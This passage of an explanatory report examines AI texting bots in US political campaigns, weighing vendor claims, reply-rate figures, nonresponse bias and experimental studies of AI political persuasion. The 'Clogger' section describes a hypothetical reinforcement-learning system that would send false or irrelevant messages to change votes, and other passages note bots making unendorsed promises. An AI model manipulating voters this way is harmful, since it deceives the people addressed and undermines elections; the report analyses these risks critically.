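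Obama's campaigns built on this by scoring individual voters. Callers asked a sample of people which candidate they supported, and analysts used the answers to estimate everyone else's support on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 70 meant that about 70 in 100 people with similar records were expected to back Obama. Denise's sentiment score of 70 describes the tone of her text, so it can't be read as a 70% chance that she will vote for Pruitt.

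The best-known microtargeting firm is Cambridge Analytica, a British-linked consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. It obtained Facebook data collected through a personality quiz app. A few hundred thousand people used the app, but it also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million people. The firm claimed that it could predict voters' personalities and write ads to match. When the story became a worldwide scandal in 2018, many people took these sales claims as a description of what the firm had done.

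Investigators confirmed that the firm had misused data but found much less evidence for the claims that it had special powers. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2019 that the firm had deceived Facebook users about the data it collected. In 2020 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology. It also concluded that the firm's predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data hadn't been used to build its models, and that some of the firm's staff had doubted the predictions. The firm's executives had conceded to The New York Times in 2017 that they never used personality profiling in Trump's campaign.

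This history is a good reason to be careful about texting firms' claims. It also shows that a campaign can mishandle people's data without gaining much influence over them. Democratic consultants Mike Nellis and Roy Moskowitz told Tech Policy Press in 2024 that many microtargeting tools were still poor and prone to error. In *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (Schallhorn, 2026), Michael Tesler, a political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, was more hopeful, saying that AI might get better at finding out what voters care about and that the benefit would be in getting people to vote.

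### Whether more conversations make the targeting "smarter"

Subtext says in its announcement that targeting and engagement become "smarter" as the platform has more conversations. This is trivially true, since every conversation adds some information about another voter. A summary of 5,000 replies is also less subject to chance than one of 50. But a bigger database doesn't by itself make a campaign better at choosing messages, and the language model stays the same unless someone retrains it, changes its instructions or gives it new information.

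To improve its targeting, the system would have to record which message each voter received and what the voter did next. It would also need a comparison, because if 5% of voters with a tax tag reply to a text about taxes, perhaps 5% would also have replied to one about health care. The campaign could find out by sending the health care text to a random subset of these voters. It would then have to use the result to choose the next round of messages, and keep repeating the process. If the campaign also kept sending a standard message to a random group, and the tailored messages outperformed the standard one by a wider margin each round, that would be evidence for Subtext's claim.

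Subtext hasn't published anything like this. Its announcement reports a peak response rate of 4.77% and, for one client, 115 donations from nearly 71,000 texts. It compares some results with industry averages but doesn't show whether results improved as conversations accumulated. The 115 donations are also not much to learn from, since spread evenly over ten issues they would come to about a dozen each.

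A system that did learn from replies would improve only on the measures the campaign chose. In September, Andrew Missey of Convos argued in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) that campaigns should focus less on measures such as clicks and more on engagement, conversation quality and relationship-building. He also recommended asking for a donation or other help only after some rapport has developed. This may well produce better conversations, but someone could score highly on engagement by arguing with the bot at length and still vote for the other candidate.

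A system designed to get replies will tend to favor provocative texts and people who like to argue. If the goal is donations, it will concentrate on supporters with money to spare, most of whom would have voted for the candidate anyway. Denise's second follow-up makes sense as an attempt to raise $15 but does nothing to win over a skeptical voter.

Votes are much harder to measure. The ballot is secret, so the campaign will never know for certain whom Denise chose. It can ask her, but she may not answer or tell the truth. Official records do show whether she voted, so turnout, the benefit Tesler expected, is easier to study. Many states report mail and early ballots as they arrive, so a campaign can use some of this information before election day, but the rest comes too late to help it.

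A campaign that wanted an accurate picture of voters would put neutral questions to a random sample and ask Denise about things she hadn't mentioned. A system built to get replies would instead keep returning to whatever got a reply last time. Each new answer about taxes would then make the tax tag look more reliable, as happened when the campaign asked Denise whether taxes were still her biggest worry.

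### Clogger

In their 2023 Scientific American essay *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig imagined a machine called Clogger that would learn from votes. Clogger would write messages for each voter and adjust them based on the voter's replies and what had worked on other people. It would use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and gets feedback on which ones work, to find the messages most likely to change a vote.

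Since only the result would matter, Clogger's messages could be false or have nothing to do with politics. It might send sports news to an opponent's likely supporters to bury the political messages they were getting. Fung and Lessig worried that the candidate with the better machine would win, and that the winner's policies might have little to do with why people had voted for that candidate. They also thought that once one campaign had a working machine, its rivals would feel compelled to get their own.

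Some of Clogger's parts existed by 2026:

| Part of Clogger | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writes a different message for each voter | In use, as in Kloiber's letters and the bots' answers |
| Adapts to a voter's replies | In use within a conversation; a vendor claim for later messages |
| Applies lessons from some voters to others | Claimed by Subtext in general terms; reported for canvassing |
| Learns by trial and error which messages change votes | No known example in a campaign |
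| Ignores whether messages are true or political | Contrary to the firms' descriptions of bots that rely on approved material |

Reinforcement learning is a standard technique, so what campaigns mainly lack is feedback to train on. Software can learn Go by playing millions of games, each with a known winner, but a campaign gets only one election and can't see how anyone voted.

The software could use a substitute, such as the support voters express in their texts. But it would then count Denise's "Great, another guy with a plan" as a success and send similar messages to other people. Surveys before and after a conversation, which researchers use to measure persuasion, would be a better substitute. None of the three texting firms has said that it trains its bots this way.

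### Different promises to different voters

Tailoring can be objectionable even when it is less powerful than Clogger. A candidate could promise Denise lower taxes and promise her neighbor more money for schools, and neither would see the other's text. If the promises conflicted, reporters and opponents might never find out. The danger is smaller if the bot draws on a single set of approved documents, although those documents may be vague.

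Stored replies make it easier for a campaign to mislead people by leaving things out. In the Overton Blue article, Kloiber compares a volunteer with a gun violence group with a member of the National Rifle Association. He writes that knowing such facts helps a campaign decide what to say and "when to leave a subject untouched". Both voters could come away thinking the candidate shared their priorities, even if every sentence they read was true.

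Campaigners can reply that politicians have always tailored their messages to what voters tell them. A canvasser records that a voter is worried about taxes, and the next person to call brings up taxes. Tom Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that Convos was doing what grassroots organizations had always wanted to do, on a scale that hadn't been possible before. Kloiber similarly argues that candidates win people over in conversations on the sidelines of events, where they can hear what is affecting someone and explain how they would help.

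This is a good defense of answering the question that a voter asked, but a weaker one of using the answer to decide what she hears for the rest of the campaign, particularly if she doesn't know that the campaign kept it. A bot also makes it easier to make conflicting promises at scale, because only the few people who write its instructions need to know. A campaign that wanted canvassers to do this on the same street would need their cooperation, and any of them could refuse or call a reporter.

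One advantage of texts over doorstep conversations is that they leave a copy. Wisconsin Public Radio could quote the bot's starter text because someone shared it. But each voter has only her own messages, so many voters would have to compare theirs to find a contradiction. Campaigns could make this easier by publishing the documents and instructions they give their bots, though none is known to have done so.

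## How many voters reply, and what their replies show

Companies that sell texting bots argue that collecting replies helps voters as well as campaigns, because a candidate who hears from more people can represent them better. Aaron Sheeks of aKillion told Javaid that the company wants "to put the microphone back in the hand of the voter". In Subtext's announcement, Sheeks also promised that candidates could "collect real polling data automatically". Marty Santalucia of Vector Political also talks about listening at a scale that campaigns have never managed before.

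Some people who don't sell bots agree. Shamaine Daniels, a Pennsylvania candidate who used the AI caller Ashley, complained to Tech Policy Press that most contact with voters is "campaigns throwing out a statement and voters catching it". An AI that asks open-ended questions and summarizes the answers could work like a focus group with thousands of members. Candidates might then depend less on consultants who recommend untested messages. Ilya Mouzykantskii, the vendor behind Ashley, wanted elected officials to have such conversations with constituents too.

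Small campaigns have the most to gain, because most city council candidates can't afford a $15,000 poll like the one Daniels described. They hear mainly from donors, activists and people who come to their events, so adding a few hundred texts from strangers could well be an improvement. Voters might also raise a subject that a pollster wouldn't have thought to ask about.

How much of an improvement depends on how many people answer and how much they resemble the people who don't.

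### What the firms count as a reply

The available figures range from under 1% to 20%:

| Source of the figure | Texts or people texted | Replies or conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convos, hypothetical example | 100,000 texts | 20,000 replies | 20% |
| Vector Political, general rate | Not given | Not given | 5–10% |
| IONCandidate, best result | Not given | Not given | 4.77% |
| IONCandidate, one client | Nearly 71,000 texts | About 1,420 replies (calculated) | 2% |
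| Vector Political, 2026 to July | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | More than 1.1 million people | More than 10,000 people | About 0.9% |

The 20% is an illustration Andrew Missey used in his September article to explain why campaigns need help with replies. It is more than 20 times the rate his own company got in Wisconsin. The 4.77% is IONCandidate's highest result. Subtext calls it nearly five times the industry standard for political mobilization, which would put the standard at about 1%.

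Vector Political's two figures seem to conflict. Javaid reports, alongside Santalucia's comments, that about 5–10% of people respond to texts. If each of the firm's 2.5 million texts went to a different person, 125,000 to 250,000 people would have replied, but Santalucia counted only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He may be counting only long exchanges. Javaid also reports that 10–20% of those who respond engage in 10 or more texts, which would be 12,500 to 50,000 people, a range that includes Santalucia's count.

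Another possibility is that the firm texted the same people repeatedly. At five texts each, it would have reached 500,000 people. If 25,000 of them replied, the reply rate would be 1% per text and 5% per person, and a firm could truthfully advertise either.

The numbers from IONCandidate's client are also inconsistent. A 2% response rate on 71,000 texts is about 1,420 replies. Subtext reports that nearly 14% of "those who engaged" became donors, which would be about 199 people if everyone who replied had engaged, but the campaign received only 115 contributions. If 115 is 14% of those who engaged, then about 820 people engaged and some 600 replied without "engaging".

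Many of those 600 may have been asking the campaign to stop texting, since they amount to about 0.8% of the texts and Subtext puts opt-outs at less than 1%. If this guess is right, about four in ten of the responses showed only that the voter wanted the texts to stop.

Voters who reply only to ask where to vote also reveal little about their priorities, so fewer people tell a campaign what they want from a representative than reply to its texts. No firm has published the smaller number.

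Reply rates may also fall as the bots become common. Democratic consultant Taryn Rosenkranz, speaking about AI phone calls, warned Tech Policy Press in 2024 that any campaign technique risks turning into spam once everyone uses it. Voters already complain about how many campaign texts they get.

### The Wisconsin Supreme Court election

The best-documented use of a texting bot in 2026 was in Wisconsin, where the liberal candidate Chris Taylor easily won a ten-year term on the state Supreme Court in April. Defend Our Courts, the outside group that paid for the bot, raised $5 million in 2025 to support three Democratic-aligned justices in Pennsylvania, all of whom won.

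Co-founder Joe Bachman told Wisconsin Public Radio that the Convos bot let the group invite voters it had identified as undecided "to a conversation". It is not clear how the group identified them.

Wisconsin Public Radio reported that more than 10,000 people responded, while Deseret News' *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. The two outlets are almost certainly using the same count, so every response may have been counted as a conversation, even if the person only wrote "who is this?" Neither outlet reports how many people wrote more than once.

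Tom Carroll's claim that such outreach hadn't been possible on this scale before is true of the number of simultaneous conversations, but not of the total. In the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, the state's Working Families Party held more than 25,605 one-on-one conversations at doors and by phone, according to its *WFP Memo* (2025), about two and a half times the bot's total. The comparison is rough, because the party counted its own conversations and the 2025 race had attracted more than $25 million from Elon Musk. Still, it suggests that the bot's main advantage was saving labor, since the party needed one of its largest spring field programs to reach its number.

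Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication technology at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, called using these bots a "slippery slope" because AI lets people spread misinformation at scale and adapt it almost as events happen. Wisconsin Public Radio didn't report any false answers from this bot.

The case offers little evidence that bots help candidates learn what voters want. Neither Convos nor Defend Our Courts appears to have published what the 10,000 people wrote, and any summary would have gone to Defend Our Courts, not to Taylor's separate campaign. Judicial candidates also aren't supposed to promise particular rulings, so Taylor could have done less with the information than a candidate for Congress.

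### Why thousands of replies are not a poll

Suppose a campaign texts a million people, 2% of them reply, and 40% of those 20,000 replies name housing as a concern. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. The campaign might conclude that almost exactly 40% of voters are worried about housing.

But the margin of error only covers the luck of the draw in a random sample, and the people who replied chose themselves. If only 25% of the people who ignored the text would have named housing, the campaign's estimate is far too high. Statisticians call this error nonresponse bias, and it follows a simple formula:

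Nonresponse bias = (1 − reply rate) × (share among repliers − share among non-repliers)

In this example, the replies overstate the true share by 0.98 × (40 − 25), or 14.7 points. The true share among everyone the campaign texted is 25.3%. A random sample of 400 people who all answered would have a margin of error of about four points, so its estimate would almost always be closer to the true share than the estimate from the 20,000 replies.

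According to the formula, raising the reply rate from 2% to 10% would only reduce the error from 14.7 points to 13.5 if the gap between repliers and non-repliers stayed the same. A campaign could reduce the error more by shrinking the gap, for instance by getting people who don't care much about politics to answer, but these people are the least likely to reply to a text about a candidate.

In the best-known example of the problem, the magazine Literary Digest mailed about 10 million mock ballots in 1936 and got more than 2 million back. It predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who then won 46 of the 48 states.

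Polls can be fairly accurate despite low response rates. The Pew Research Center's telephone surveys had a response rate of only 6% in 2018, and many polls still came reasonably close to election results around that time. Good pollsters start with a random sample and ask everyone the same questions, and whether someone agrees to answer a general survey usually has little to do with their opinion on housing. A campaign bot's text about a particular candidate, by contrast, gives fans, opponents and people with a grievance much more reason to reply than anyone else. Polls also go wrong when willingness to answer is related to people's politics, which is one of the leading explanations for why they underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2020.

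In the September article, Missey described people who reply as "your most engaged audience." Campaigns therefore have a good reason to answer them promptly, but Sheeks shouldn't call their replies polling data, because a poll also has to include people who aren't engaged.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

Pollsters correct for some of these differences by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population. Texting campaigns are in a good position to do this, because their voter files also cover people who never replied and often include an estimate of whether each voter owns their home.

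Suppose renters are 30% of the people in the housing example but 60% of those who replied. Half of the renters and a quarter of the homeowners who replied named housing, which gives the 40%. If the campaign weights the replies so that renters count for 30% and homeowners for 70%, the estimate drops to 32.5%, about halfway to the true figure.

The remaining error arises because renters who worried about housing were more likely to reply than those who didn't. The campaign can't weight for this because the voter file doesn't show how worried people were before they got the text.

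Weighting can also give a few replies too much influence. If voters under 25 are 10% of the list but only 1% of the replies, each of their replies counts ten times, and a few unusual ones can change the result. Weighting also can't account for people who aren't on the list, so even a perfectly weighted summary of the Wisconsin replies would describe only the voters whom Defend Our Courts had classed as undecided and had a phone number for.

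A survey about Covid-19 vaccines shows how much error can remain after weighting. In 2021, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University were collecting about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the weighted results with official vaccination figures. They found that in May the survey overestimated the share of American adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. An Axios–Ipsos poll with only about 1,000 respondents at a time was much more accurate.

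Campaigns have no official count of what voters care about, so they would be unlikely to notice an error of this size.

### How the opening question steers the answers

The Wisconsin bot's starter text asked voters whether they had questions about Taylor's record. A voter worried mainly about rent had no obvious reason to mention it to a bot offering to discuss a judge. A summary of the replies might therefore understate how many people in Wisconsin care about rent.

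Naming an issue in a question makes voters more likely to choose it. After the 2008 presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their choice. When people answered in their own words, 35% named the economy. When interviewers read out a list of five issues that included it, 58% did. The fictional Alan Pruitt campaign asked Denise about the cost of living, so her reply shows which costs bother her, but not whether she cares more about them than about crime or abortion.

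The bot's later messages can steer people too. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that voters may receive promises the campaign might not endorse. If a voter responded warmly to such a promise, the software could record her as a supporter because of a policy the candidate has never proposed.

A campaign could measure part of this effect by randomly assigning voters to different starter texts. One could ask about the cost of living, another about crime, and a third only what the voter would like the candidate to work on. If housing comes up in 40% of the replies to one text and 15% of the replies to another, the campaign would know not to trust either percentage. The test would add almost no cost, because the campaign has to send a starter text anyway, but it would not reduce the nonresponse problem.

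### AI interviewers and public consultations

The problems with who replies and what they are asked are separate from how well AI can interview. In *Conversations at Scale* (2024), Geiecke and Jaravel had a language model conduct written interviews and ask follow-up questions based on each answer. Sociology PhD students who evaluated the transcripts judged them to be about as good as interviews by an average human expert under the same conditions. But the researchers recruited participants who had agreed to an interview, and the model wasn't campaigning for a candidate.

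Schneier and Sanders wrote in late 2025 about a more political project, in which the pollster Scott Rasmussen's Napolitan Institute would use AI to draw out and summarize the views of at least five people from every congressional district. The total would be at least 2,175 people, about a fifth of the number who replied to the Wisconsin bot. Five people can't represent a district, and whether all of them together represent the country depends on how the institute picks them. Still, the plan would include people from every district, while there is no guarantee that any particular group of voters will reply to a texting bot.

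Governments have also used AI to process public comments. Washington, D.C., Mayor Muriel Bowser worked with labs at MIT and Stanford to gather residents' views on the city's AI policy with a tool called deliberation.io. The older vTaiwan project used Pol.is, in which participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that different groups support. Schneier and Sanders credit vTaiwan with showing that such tools can "radically improve trust in government", and think AI gives American candidates a similar opportunity to take voters' views into account.

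People choose whether to take part in these consultations, just as they choose whether to text a bot, so the percentages have the same weakness. But Pol.is participants can see what others wrote and where they agree. A voter who texts a campaign's bot can't see other people's replies. If the candidate later claims that thousands of voters asked for a tax cut, the voter can't check whether they did, or whether the bot brought up taxes first.

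Campaigns can learn a lot from replies without treating them as a poll. A candidate can learn from a single text about a problem that nobody on the staff had heard of, and the campaign can then pay for a survey question to find out how common it is. If 30 people in one town ask where their polling place has moved, the campaign should tell the rest of the town without waiting for a survey.

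## Whether tailored messages persuade better

The Pruitt campaign could gain nothing from using what Denise said, even if it recorded it accurately. A text about her property tax helps only if it works better than the text the campaign would have sent anyway.

Experiments show fairly clearly that a conversation with an AI can change people's political views. There is much weaker evidence that the AI is more persuasive when it knows something about the person. Most news coverage of persuasive chatbots is about the conversations, but stored replies are useful for persuasion only to the extent that knowing about a person makes the AI more persuasive.

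### Whether conversations with AI change political views

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run before the 2024 presidential election, in which 2,306 Americans talked with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale of candidate preference, people who got the pro-Harris AI finished 2.9 points closer to Harris than people who got the pro-Trump one. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data, was 2.0 to 3.7 points. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris AI.

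Lin and colleagues found larger effects when they repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. In both countries, people who talked to the opposing AIs ended up about 10 points apart, or roughly 5 points of movement toward each candidate. In a test on a Massachusetts ballot question about psychedelic drugs, the gap was 23 points among the 193 participants without extreme views. Most people had presumably made up their minds about Trump but had barely thought about psychedelics. A bot working for an obscure judge or House candidate might therefore move people more than the presidential result suggests.

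These effects fade. More than a month later, a little over a third of the American shift remained, or about a quarter assuming everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old view. By then, the difference between the two groups' candidate preferences was no longer statistically significant in a direct comparison.

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led three more large studies. The first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

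Two 2026 papers compare AI with existing campaign methods. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, talking with an AI raised support for letting immigrants in the country illegally pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate (standard errors 0.9 and 1.3). On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was 13.6 points and a campaign ad's was 5.9, but the ad's figure comes from an earlier study and is adjusted for differences between the participants. These effects are based on how many people moved from opposition or indifference to support, so they aren't comparable with points on Lin and colleagues' scale. Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterward.

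The other paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did (interval 3.1 to 6.1) and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5). When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

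Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words and a human typing speed, its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points to nearly 10, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A texting bot answers quickly, but a 294-word text message would be unusual, so the limited version is probably the better guide to how a texting bot would perform.

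### What knowing about the person adds

The most direct test of tailored messages is by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on whether teachers should bring their own political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's starting position in one of four ways:

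- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's demographic and political traits
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind

Compared with control groups that got no persuasion, the generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation all worked about equally well. The interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected it to do best and the generic message to do worst. The interview had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The other approaches moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with similar effects on willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the message's position. Tailoring may have had a small benefit, since the experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points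 between approaches. The researchers measured opinions right after a single session, so the results can't show whether the effects of tailored messages last longer.

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study was large enough to detect a smaller benefit. The researchers gave models personal information in three ways. They put the participant's starting opinion, and a written explanation of it, into the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations labeled with this information and nine personal details, such as age and party. The third method used the same data to train a second model that picked the most promising of several draft replies. Across all three methods, personal information added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

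The Polish experiment came closer to what a campaign bot does. In the standard version, the researchers told the AI which candidate the person preferred, how likely they were to vote, which issue they cared about most and, in their own words, why. In another version, they told it to give broad arguments and not to respond to the person's views or concerns. This reduced the 9.9-point gap between the people who talked to each of the two AIs by 1.6 points, but the estimate was so uncertain that personalization could have added 6 points or taken away 3. Telling the AI to avoid facts had a much clearer effect, reducing the gap by 7.7 points.

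| Study | What the AI knew | Comparison | Added effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political traits | A generic message | None detected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Starting opinion and reasons; personal details in some versions | A conversation without this information | 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Preferred candidate, main issue and reasons | A conversation that ignored the person's concerns | 1.6 points (−2.9 to 6.0), measured as the gap between two opposing AIs |

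*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) collected participants' ages, political orientations and descriptions of a value that mattered to them, then used these profiles to tailor arguments on ten political topics. Every model tailored its arguments in the same way, and the only texts that weren't personalized were the control group's neutral ones. The study can therefore compare models, but it can't separate the effect of the profile from the effect of the argument.

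### Why studies of tailoring disagree

Earlier research gave campaigns some reason to expect tailored messages to persuade better. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on persuasion by language models, notes that messages matched to people's personalities or values have been more persuasive than generic ones, and that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. It also cites large studies that found tailoring had little benefit over a strong generic prompt. Argyle and colleagues also describe earlier findings as mixed.

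Researchers disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different alternatives. An AI that knows someone's age and beats a human debater might have won without that information. Tailoring also seems more effective when researchers compare a tailored message with a weak generic one than when they compare it with the best generic argument the same model can write.

Even the models without personal information in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study could respond to what participants revealed in conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the added benefit of having personal information beforehand. The Polish comparison removed both the advance information and the responses, which may be why its estimate is higher, though that estimate is too uncertain to be sure. A texting bot can respond to Denise's complaint about the care home without anyone storing it. If most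 of the benefit comes from responding to what she just said, the campaign could delete the conversation afterward and lose little of that benefit.

The kind of information should matter too. A campaign that knows only that a voter is a 54-year-old independent has little idea which argument will persuade her. When Argyle and colleagues summarized GPT-4's arguments, the core points were largely the same with and without a profile, so it isn't surprising that the effects were similar. Subtext claims that people's own words work better, which is plausible, but when Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's own explanations of their views, no method of using them added even a full point. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain fact about a person might work better than the traits they used. A voter might reveal such a fact to a texting bot, but none of the firms has shown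 that this happens.

### The untested loop

No published experiment appears to have tested the firms' feedback loop by using a recorded concern in a later text. In the experiments by Lin and Hackenburg, the AI used people's answers within minutes, and those answers came from survey questions, so the AI didn't rely on tags that could be wrong. A campaign's later message might arrive weeks afterward and rely on a record as flawed as Denise's. It would also usually begin as a single text, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring single messages.

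A campaign that ran its own randomized test of tailored and generic texts would struggle to detect a benefit as small as the 0.43 points Hackenburg and colleagues found. Suppose 10,000 people have replied, as in Wisconsin, and about half of them would vote for the candidate anyway. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about two percentage points. Even if the campaign could see how everyone voted, it would need more than 400,000 repliers to have a good chance of detecting so small a gain. At a 1% reply rate, that means texting over 40 million people. A bot firm that says its clients' results prove the value of tailoring is therefore either seeing a much larger effect than researchers have found or mistaking chance variation for an effect.

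Stored conversations could also show what persuades people in general. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best predicted effect. This made two open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive, and leading commercial models about 0.6 points more persuasive. Training the open models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

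This is the best evidence that a bot could get better as its firm collects more conversations, as Subtext claims. However, the researchers asked participants for their opinions before and after each conversation, and none of the texting firms has said it does this.

### From an experiment to an election

To estimate how many votes a bot could win, multiply the number of people texted by the share who have a conversation and by the effect of a conversation on their votes. If a campaign texts 1 million people, 1% of them converse with the bot and the effect is three percentage points, it gains 300 votes:

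1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 300

The three-point effect is an assumption. Someone can move from 20 to 23 on a 100-point preference scale and still vote for the other candidate, so a three-point move doesn't mean that three people in 100 change their vote. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote. In the US, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked with the pro-Harris AI, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 among those who talked with the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre.

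The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| The campaign texts 100,000 people | 30 |
| 0.1% converse, because most replies are requests to stop or simple questions | 30 |
| 5% converse | 1,500 |
| 10% converse | 3,000 |
| The effect is 1 point | 100 |
| The effect is 10 points | 1,000 |
| Only a third of the effect lasts until people vote | 100 |
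| Tailoring adds 0.43 points | 343 |

The 5% and 10% rows use the general reply rate that Javaid reported, which is generous because not every reply becomes a conversation. The campaign would gain 10,000 votes with a 10% conversation rate and a 10-point effect, but only 10 votes with a 0.1% rate and a one-point effect.

The last row is the most relevant to the stored data. Even if every point of opinion change translated fully into votes, knowing about people in advance would add 43 votes per million people texted. A campaign could gain more by getting a few thousand more people to reply.

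In Wisconsin, a three-point effect on the people who replied to the bot would have produced about 300 votes in a race that wasn't close. Wisconsin Public Radio reported no measurement of the bot's effect on votes. A voter who switches from the opponent changes the margin by two votes, but 300 votes would still rarely decide an election, though a 2020 House race in Iowa was won by six.

The calculation also leaves out the 99% who don't converse. If the starter text put off three in every 10,000 of them, the campaign would lose about 300 votes and the benefit would disappear.

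A plain reminder to vote could matter more than a tailored message. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) describes a field experiment with about 7.1 million people during the 2018 midterms. The researchers sent ordinary texts, without AI, that required no reply, then checked official records to see who voted. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 more voters per million people texted. Messages worked best when they mentioned Election Day and the social side of voting, while those that only encouraged early voting just led people to vote sooner. The effect may be smaller now that people get so many campaign texts, and not every extra voter will support the sender's candidate. But a campaign that texted mostly its own supporters could gain more votes this way than from the 300 conversions in the example.

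### People outside paid surveys

Researchers paid people to take part in the persuasion experiments, and some experiments required a minimum number of exchanges. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders, half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, predicted in The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". Campaign reply rates support that view.

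People who do reply may also react differently from survey participants. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee warned that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian data, people who trusted AI more tended to change their minds more, which is consistent with that warning. A texting bot might attract such people, but it also attracts committed supporters and people who want to argue.

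A bot that introduces itself as working for a candidate might be less persuasive than the chatbots in most experiments, because its political side is obvious. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief warning before the conversation offers some protection. But Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so this knowledge doesn't make people immune.

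No published field experiment from 2026 appears to have randomly assigned voters to a campaign's AI texting bot and measured what they did. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes one of the closest substitutes, an experiment with roughly 148,000 voters in the Houston area whom a machine learning model had identified as conservatives likely to distrust elections. About half of them received texts, videos, ads and postcards about officials' safeguards, but the campaign didn't raise their trust. The experiment shows that predicting who has a concern is easier than changing it, although the messages weren't tailored to each person and didn't allow for conversation.

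### Opinions and political action

Campaigns also want people to vote, donate and volunteer. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Talking with the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something nonpolitical.

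Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but of the eight strategies in the second experiment, it had the smallest effect on signing. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters.

This makes it risky to conclude from opinion studies that voter data are useless. The most valuable item on a voter's record might be which side she is on, because the campaign can use it to decide whether to argue with her or remind her to vote. The software got this item wrong for Denise.

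Tailoring may also do more for turnout than for opinion. In the Polish experiment, supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski said they were 4.4 points more likely to vote after talking with the AI that backed him than after talking with the one that backed his rival, Karol Nawrocki. This effect disappeared when the AI didn't personalize its arguments, and the difference was statistically significant. But Nawrocki's supporters showed no comparable effect, so this may be a chance result. It also reflects only what people said they would do.

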